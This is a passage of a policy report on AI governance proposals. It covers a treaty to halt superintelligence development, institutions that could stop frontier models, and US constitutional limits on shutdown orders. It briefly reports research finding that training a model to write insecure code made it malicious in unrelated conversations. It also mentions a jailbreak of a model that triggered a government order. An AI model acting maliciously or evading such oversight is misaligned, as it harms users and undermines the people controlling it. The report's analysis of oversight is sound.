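The main reward for joining is access to chips. The draft would normally allow members to sell AI chips to each other but not to non-members. Members could also stop non-members from renting chips over the internet. In 2024, Belfield proposed a similar bargain in which an international agency would check each country's AI regulation, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips.

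This is a strong incentive for a country without a chip industry. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. The incentive is weaker for China, which is building its own supply chain. Scher and colleagues also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. Since members could use their chips only to run existing models and train small ones, the offer appeals more to a government that wants to use AI than to one that wants to build the best models.

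A member's incentive to cheat depends on its chance of getting caught and on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Suppose a country values being first to superintelligence at 100 and would lose 20 if others caught and stopped it. If it sees no danger in the technology, it gains on average by cheating unless the chance of getting caught is above about 83%. Now suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the system would destroy it, a loss of 1,000. Getting there first is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10, so the country has no reason to cheat even if it would never be caught.

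Verification matters most for governments that doubt superintelligence is dangerous, but they are also the least likely to sign an agreement. Governments that do fear it would still want inspections, because they can't be sure that the others share their fear.

### Lessons from arms control

Much of the draft has precedents. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great powers listed their warships and scrapped dozens of them. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons under the START I treaty of 1991, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras. Taiwan's position also has a parallel, since it isn't a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts the agency's inspections through an arrangement with the United States.

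Scher and colleagues say themselves that precedents show such measures are possible, not that they would work for AI. Several differences count against the comparison:

- The non-proliferation treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built nuclear weapons. The world has lived with those failures, whereas MIRI thinks that a single superintelligence could be fatal.
- A stock of uranium doesn't become more powerful each year, while the same chips can train better models whenever someone improves the methods.
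- Inspectors can count missiles. A room full of chips looks much the same whether they are answering customers' questions or training a banned model.
- The superpowers had seen what nuclear weapons do. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and governments disagree about whether it would be dangerous.

The nuclear powers left underground explosions out of their 1963 test ban because these were hard to detect. A first AI treaty might similarly cover only data centres with at least 10,000 chips. It would be much easier to verify than the treaty MIRI proposes, but 1,000 hidden chips could exceed MIRI's training limit in less than two weeks.

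### The costs of a long halt

Amodei (2026) argues for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that China criticised, but also describes the harm that delay could do. Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions losing a parent to a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep today's models and that specialised medical AI could continue. That would preserve some of the benefits, but not those that require a more capable general system.

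A halt of several decades needs a stronger case than one of five years, because a longer delay could mean more deaths that advanced AI would have prevented. Suppose a halt removes a 10% risk that AI kills all 8 billion people now alive, which saves 800 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, and after about 27 years these would outnumber the lives saved. If the halt removed only half the risk, that point would come after about 13 years. This calculation understates the case for a halt, because it assumes that AI would start preventing these deaths immediately and ignores everyone who would be born later if humanity survived.

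Another drawback is that the agreement gives the United States and China so much power. They could amend it for everybody, while other members could only make recommendations. They would also control the supply of chips and could question researchers around the world. Scher and colleagues answer that, without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling superintelligence. But that is one of the worst alternatives, and a world with several competing developers, all subject to the law, might concentrate power less than either that outcome or the treaty. MIRI thinks the danger of lock-in is relatively low if countries build the off switch together, and higher if a halt comes after one of them has gained a decisive advantage.

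The risk of war is harder to answer. The precedents Scher and colleagues cite for attacks on a forbidden project are the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Members of the agreement would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a nuclear-armed country outside it would have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues argue that a clear threat deters violations and so makes attacks less likely. This is plausible if everyone believes that superintelligence could kill them, but a government that disagreed would see the bombing of its data centre as ordinary aggression.

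### Ending the halt

The draft has no end date and no test for lifting the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that leaders might require: several years of success in solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), broad agreement that the methods would work for superintelligence, controls against misuse, and a single development project under international supervision. They think a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk but might not be enough.

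To meet these conditions, researchers would have to show that their methods work on systems more capable than any they could legally train. They could study existing models, and the technical body could permit larger experiments, but concluding that the methods would work on more capable systems would still require judgement. Because the council needs consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place after the other considered the problem solved.

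Scher and colleagues doubt the argument that a short pause would be enough because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. Early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and more capable ones may not be trustworthy. Scher and colleagues also accept that the halt might not last as long as necessary. If leaders suspected a secret project, they might decide that building superintelligence themselves was the smaller risk.

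### Support in 2026

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Statements in 2026 had more powerful backers but weaker demands.

In the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea. The letter doesn't call for a slowdown yet, so it supports something like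 MIRI's Off Switch but not a Halt.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories who disagree even about the Off Switch. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

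Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Washington in September. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another round of talks by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Scher and colleagues include a direct line between officials among the early steps towards their proposed agreement. The same stage includes advance notice of large training runs and yearly confidential reports on the most important systems, but neither appears in the published results of the summit.

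On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*). Countries could do all of this without limiting training. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year and has promised to urge his successor to make the framework a priority.

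## Who would hold the power to stop AI, and its legal limits

Even under an international agreement, each government would have to decide which of its own officials could stop an AI system. No US agency has a general power to do so. Proposals differ over whether that power should go to a registry office, a safety agency, an industry-funded body or a set of licensed private regulators. The US Constitution would limit how the power could be used, whoever held it.

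### Four institutions

Hadfield's registry would be an office inside a government department. It would set no safety standard and would rely on whatever tests developers had run, but it could suspend a model's registration.

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for oversight closer to that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. Qualified outsiders would test each frontier model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release.

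Anthropic (2026) published the details alongside the essay. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The financial condition would exclude small laboratories despite the low compute threshold. Developers would test their own models and hire at least one independent evaluator to review the results. If a developer broke the rules, the agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

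Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The body would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model and design the safety tests. Laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

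Regulatory markets are the least familiar of the four. Hadfield developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license competing private companies to work out how AI developers should achieve them.

| | Registry office | Amodei's agency | Hassabis's standards body | Regulatory market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Nobody; the law only sets the questions | Congress and the agency | The body | Government sets outcomes; private regulators set technical rules |
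| Who tests | Developers, if they choose | Developers and independent evaluators, or the agency | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Private regulators |
| Who can stop a system | The office | The agency, or a court at its request | Nobody at first; later, a model that failed could not be deployed | Government, by penalising developers that lack a regulator's approval |
| Who pays | Unspecified; New York charges developers | Public money or a shared industry fund, for evaluators | Mostly the industry | Developers, through fees |

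Hassabis's plan would at first lack FINRA's most important power, which is to expel a firm and so bar it from the market. A laboratory could decline to submit a model to the new body. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, points out that international bodies on banking and money laundering worked because breaking their rules had real consequences. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," he says in a TechCentral article. OpenAI's plan has the same weakness, because its evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

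Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories. Such a slowdown might need an act of Congress even if every laboratory agreed, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from jointly restricting what they produce.

The AI industry could fund oversight without controlling it. If a statute fixed a levy on revenue, a laboratory could not withhold payment after a bad test result. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion would raise $81 million, more than five times the budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre.

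### A regulatory market for biological risk

Hadfield uses biological weapons as an example of how a regulatory market would work:

1. The government sets an outcome. A model must not raise the risk that a terrorist group or other non-state actor develops a biological weapon above the risk from existing tools without AI.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which have to show that their methods achieve this outcome.
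3. Each regulator devises its own tests and rules. One might hire biologists to question the model, while another might build an AI system to do the questioning.
4. A developer chooses a regulator, pays it and gives it access to the model.
5. A developer in good standing with its regulator is in good standing with the government. A developer that has no regulator, or loses its regulator's approval, faces penalties.
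6. The government keeps checking the regulators, and suspends or cancels the licence of any whose methods fall short.

Under a regulatory market, elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, which AI companies now largely decide for themselves. Good tests barely exist yet, but Hadfield expects competition in such a market to draw investment into inventing them, much as it does in other industries.

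The sixth step is the hardest. Officials can count driverless car accidents, but biological attacks are so rare that they could learn very little from the results. Suppose a careful regulator's clients leave the yearly chance of an attack at 1%, while a careless regulator's clients raise it to 2%. The chance of ten years without an attack is 90% in the first case and 82% in the second, so after a decade without one, officials would still have almost no idea which regulator was careless.

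Governments would have to check the regulators' tests instead. For example, they could secretly submit a model that they know gives dangerous help and see which regulators approve it. But this takes expertise that governments lack. Hadfield replies that supervising a few regulators, who must hand over whatever data the government demands, should be easier than supervising AI companies directly.

There may also be too few frontier developers to support a market of regulators. Five to ten developers might support only two or three regulators for biological risk, and if there were two, cancelling one's licence would leave a monopoly. All the clients of the regulator that lost its licence would need a new one at once. Hadfield wants rules that let companies move their data easily, but the government would probably also have to allow a grace period, during which models the discredited regulator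 had approved would stay in use.

### Choosing the most lenient regulator

Developers that choose and pay their own regulator have a reason to pick an undemanding one. Hadfield accepts that private regulators will want to please their customers, and regards some of this as useful because it encourages them to find cheaper ways of achieving the same safety. But a lax regulator would lose all its business if the government cancelled its licence, and its rivals have a reason to report it. She thinks private regulators would probably be no easier for industry to capture than public ones, whose budgets depend on politicians and whose staff may hope for jobs in industry.

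The threat of losing a licence works better the more likely officials are to carry it out. Suppose a strict regulator earns $20 million a year in profit and a lenient one earns $30 million because it attracts more clients. At a discount rate of 10%, the strict regulator is worth $200 million. The lenient one is worth $30 million divided by the sum of 10% and its yearly chance of losing its licence, so it is worth more than the strict one if that chance is below 5%. If leniency doubles the profit to $40 million, the threshold rises to 10%.

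Anthropic calls the problem "evaluator shopping" and suggests remedies for its own scheme. A government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and could randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay evaluators so that none depended on a single customer. Evaluators would have to disclose any shares they held in AI companies, and might have to wait before taking a job at one.

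Assigning regulators to developers at random removes most of the reward for leniency, but it also removes the reward for doing the work better or more cheaply, which is the main attraction of a market. A reasonable compromise would be to let developers choose a regulator for routine work and have a second, randomly assigned regulator check the most capable models before release.

Lenient evaluators would do particular damage under one of Anthropic's options for preventing overreach, which would let the agency act only on listed violations and not on its own assessment of a model's risk. One listed violation is a finding of significant risk of catastrophe in either the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation. An evaluator that leniently found no such risk could prevent the agency from acting on that ground, unless officials could show that the evaluator was unqualified, had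 a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access.

### The present American arrangement

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Anthropic shutdown. It gave agencies until 1 August to create a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A model that reaches the test's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

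The developer of a covered model may give the government up to 30 days of access to the model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Officials had planned for 90 days but shortened the period after companies objected, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

Agencies finished the framework by the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Companies agreed to the arrangement at a White House meeting on 4 August. The administration does not plan to publish it, so most of the industry does not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are.

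CAISI also tests models under separate agreements with five companies, which did not include Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024 and renegotiated them in 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their own (Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*).

Both arrangements are voluntary, and neither gives officials the power to block a release. The executive order expressly rules out using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that participation may still be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny. Companies have reason to fear that scrutiny after the export controls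 of June.

Under the voluntary framework, officials may learn that a model is dangerous, but they need the developer's consent or authority under another law to stop it. The framework defines covered models only by their cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping people make pathogens.

### Authority from Congress

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts would treat a licensing system for training and releasing models and a system for classifying AI research as secret. Scher also worked on MIRI's draft treaty. Mark and Scher both favour such controls, so they may somewhat overstate what courts would allow.

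They conclude that either policy would need a new statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general power over power-plant emissions to make the industry shift from coal to other sources. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

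No existing law gives an agency clear power over frontier models in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards but not enforce them. President Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to require reports, but the Act is meant to secure supplies for national defence, and Mark and Scher think it would be a risky basis for restricting releases. Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it, so judges never ruled on whether the Act allowed it.

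A statute would not be enough if the agency then had to follow ordinary procedure. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a compute threshold would be twice as lax when it took effect as when the agency proposed it. A registry would also need approval for a new standard questionnaire whenever it changed its form, and that approval can add more than 200 days.

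Congress can exempt an agency from these steps. Agencies can also skip public comment for "good cause", though courts read this exception narrowly. In 2004, judges accepted it for a rule that let officials quickly revoke the licences of pilots they considered a security threat. But a district court later rejected it for the requirement to wear masks on public transport during the Covid pandemic.

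### Release, research and free speech

The First Amendment protects speech from government interference, and courts are particularly suspicious of "prior restraints", which stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. A ban on releasing a model could be a prior restraint only if the model counts as speech.

The best-known case dates from the 1990s, when export rules required Daniel Bernstein to get a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal court agreed that the source code was speech, but the case ended without a binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write and discuss them. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read. Text that a person produces with a model is probably protected as that person's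 speech.

If a court treated releasing a model as speech, a licensing system could still survive, but it would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Rules that target the content of speech, such as instructions for making a pathogen, would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, while content-neutral rules would need only a substantial connection to an important public interest.

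Mark and Scher think AI rules could meet even the stricter test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching conflict resolution to two groups designated as terrorist, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States.

Registration is easier to defend than licensing. An appeals court has upheld a requirement that sellers of trading-advice software register with the federal commodities regulator.

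Bans on research would face the hardest legal test. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about designing nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Mark and Scher suggest that Congress could pass a similar law for sensitive AI research. But enforcing it against someone who wanted to publish would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

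The government has persuaded a court to block publication in a born-secret case only once, in 1979, when a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. The judge had Hiroshima as evidence of what nuclear weapons could do. Mark and Scher admit that no comparable demonstration exists for AI.

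The First Amendment is a serious problem for MIRI's draft treaty, which would forbid members to publish research that makes training much more efficient. A treaty can't override the amendment, so an American court could refuse to enforce that ban even if the Senate had approved the treaty.

Voluntary secrecy avoids the constitutional problem. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues chose not to publish a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, but this protects only what their own staff discover.

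### The case that a model is speech

A developer's lawyer could answer that Mark and Scher draw the line between algorithms and weights in the wrong place. A language model's main function is to produce language, and its weights produce that language. If the government banned the weights, it would also ban everything people would have used them to write. The Supreme Court has protected the means of publishing as well as the words. In 1983 it struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

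The argument doesn't require a machine to have rights, because the First Amendment also protects readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh uses this case to argue that speech can deserve protection for the listener's sake even when the speaker has no rights.

The lawyer could add that safety rules change what models say about other subjects. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. A developer that retrained a model to satisfy an official might therefore also change how it discussed politics. An official who could block a release until the model's answers improved might also start to care about its political answers. This can lead to models like China's DeepSeek R1, which declines to discuss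 the Tiananmen Square protests.

These arguments are strong against research bans and vague standards such as preventing misinformation, but weaker where the danger is something a system does, such as breaking into a company's computers. Courts have repeatedly upheld limits on software because of what it does, including limits on files for making guns with a 3D printer. An order to shut down a whole model because of one dangerous ability is an intermediate case, since it would also end much lawful writing and reading. A judge would more readily accept an order that disabled only that ability.

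### Hearings before and after an order

The government must also follow a fair procedure before it deprives anyone of property, which usually means notice, a hearing, and an impartial decision-maker. Courts decide how much procedure is enough by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, and the public interest in acting quickly.

A registration or licence that a company relies on would probably count as property. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia had suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after accidents without considering whether they were at fault. The Supreme Court required the state to hold a hearing on fault before suspending a licence. By the same reasoning, an agency running a registry should hear from the developer before removing a model over an incomplete form.

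In an emergency, the government can sometimes act before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials destroy food they considered unfit to eat without first giving its owner a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. A model that is helping people make a pathogen is at least as urgent a threat as unfit food. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an immediate shutdown in such a case, but only if the government has evidence of the emergency.

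Legislators can affect how strong a developer's claim is. When a Wisconsin university chose not to renew a teacher's one-year contract, the teacher had no right to a hearing, because the contract promised no job beyond that year. A registration that expired every year would likewise give the developer a weaker claim than one with no end date. It would also make the developer's future income less certain, so investors would pay less for it.

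### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Mark and Scher note that this requirement might apply to money a developer has spent on a model it then can't release, but they leave the question to others.

Older cases suggest that a developer would struggle to get compensation for an order against a dangerous model. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused to make the state compensate a brewer whose business had ended when Kansas banned alcohol. For most other regulation, courts consider how much value the owner loses, what investors could reasonably have expected, and the kind of action the government took. A developer that trained its model after Congress had passed a shutdown law could hardly call an order unexpected, and it would still own the weights.

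A general halt would be more expensive to defend. Companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, assuming they will be allowed to keep training models. If the government seized their chips, it would very probably have to pay for them. Owners would have a weaker claim to compensation under MIRI's draft treaty, which lets them keep their chips under inspection.

The government could also owe companies money if a registry disclosed their trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data a company had submitted to register pesticides, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential.

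Congress could compensate developers for mistaken orders even where the Constitution doesn't require it. A system that earns $3 billion a year would lose about $156 million in revenue during a 19-day shutdown, ten times CAISI's annual budget. Compensation might make developers more willing to obey, but it should come from general funds, because officials who had to pay it from their agency's budget would hesitate to act.

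### Political misuse

An official who can shut down a company's main product can use the threat to punish criticism or to extract favours. The events of 2026 show how hard such abuse would be to rule out, though they don't prove that it happened. The February ban on federal use and the June export controls both applied only to Anthropic, and the government published no technical evidence that would let outsiders check its reasons for the June order.

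The R Street Institute warned that the export-control order had become a tool that officials could use against any company "that becomes inconvenient". In an interview with Slaughter and May, David Kappos and Ryan Wichtowski of the law firm Cravath worried that a few individuals make the decisions. For example, Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to the Treasury Secretary, although Treasury doesn't oversee AI testing. Kappos and Wichtowski also worry that a classified threshold makes officials less accountable, because developers can't see the limit they have to stay below.

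Existing law gives developers some protection against abuse of a power to halt AI. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use regulatory threats against private companies to suppress speech. A company can also sue if the government singles it out for no rational reason, as an Illinois village did when it demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner and 15 feet from others. But a developer would have to prove a bad motive in the first kind of case, and almost any plausible safety reason would defeat the second.

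How exposed the power is to outside pressure also depends on which institution holds it. A minister can give orders to a registry office inside the ministry. An agency is better protected only if the president can't dismiss its head at will. Hassabis wants independent experts on the standards body's board. They would help protect it from politicians, but large laboratories might still press for benchmarks that suited them. In a regulatory market, no single regulator could stop the whole industry, although the government could put pressure on all the regulators through their licences.

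Officials can also protect a dangerous model out of political favour by refusing to order a halt, and limits on when they may issue an order don't prevent that. Without delaying any order, Congress could require officials to explain in writing, subject to review by an inspector general, why they declined to act after an evaluator reported a serious danger.

### Safeguards and what they cost in speed

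The table lists safeguards that a shutdown law could include. The time limits are illustrative.

| Safeguard | What the law would require | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Defined triggers | Officials may act only on dangers listed in the law | None for a listed danger; months for one that nobody foresaw |
| Written findings | A short statement of the danger and the evidence before the order, and a full report within a week | A few hours |
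| Time limit | The order lapses after 14 days unless a court extends it | None at first, but the repair may take longer than the order lasts |
| Court review before the order | A judge must agree first | Hours to several days |
| Court review after the order | A hearing within three days | None |
| Proportionate measures | Officials use the mildest step that removes the danger | Minutes if the developer has prepared one; days or weeks if not |

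Defined triggers give the best protection against political misuse, but they can also prevent an agency from acting when it should. Under the narrowest version of Anthropic's scheme, Amazon's report about Fable 5 would not have been enough for the agency to act, because the list of violations does not include jailbreaks discovered by other companies. A better list would include credible evidence from any source that a model gives substantial help with one of the four named dangers. The agency would then need to record why it found the evidence credible.

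Written findings take little effort for what they achieve. In June, a page of technical detail about the jailbreak would have taken officials a few hours at most to write and might have saved Anthropic's engineers much more time. Officials could keep sensitive evidence in a classified annex for the developer's cleared staff and the judge.

Whether a court should review an order before or after it takes effect depends on the danger. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *D* the harm that a dangerous model does each day and *C* the daily cost of shutting down a safe one. Acting first is better if:

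p × D > (1 − p) × C

A system that earns $3 billion a year earns about $8.2 million a day. If there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, acting first is justified when the harm would exceed about $74 million a day. The harm from help with a pathogen could easily exceed that amount, while the harm from bad legal advice probably would not. The threshold would be higher for a model that hospitals and banks depend on, because the cost of halting it would include their losses.

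Anthropic suggests that the agency should normally have to sue, but could impose a provisional order when a catastrophe was imminent. The order would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Similarly, American surveillance law allows the attorney general to authorise surveillance immediately in an emergency, but requires him or her to apply to a special court within seven days.

A 14-day limit would have expired before Anthropic regained full access in June, so the department would have had to defend its case to a judge partway through. That would have taken officials' time while they were checking the repair, and it would have forced them to state what repair would be enough, which they never did publicly.

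Proportionate measures need the most preparation. The classifier that blocked Amazon's technique was a milder remedy than a shutdown, but it didn't exist on the night of the June order. If developers had to build and rehearse ways to disable particular abilities before releasing a model, officials could within minutes order them to disable one ability and leave the rest of the model running.
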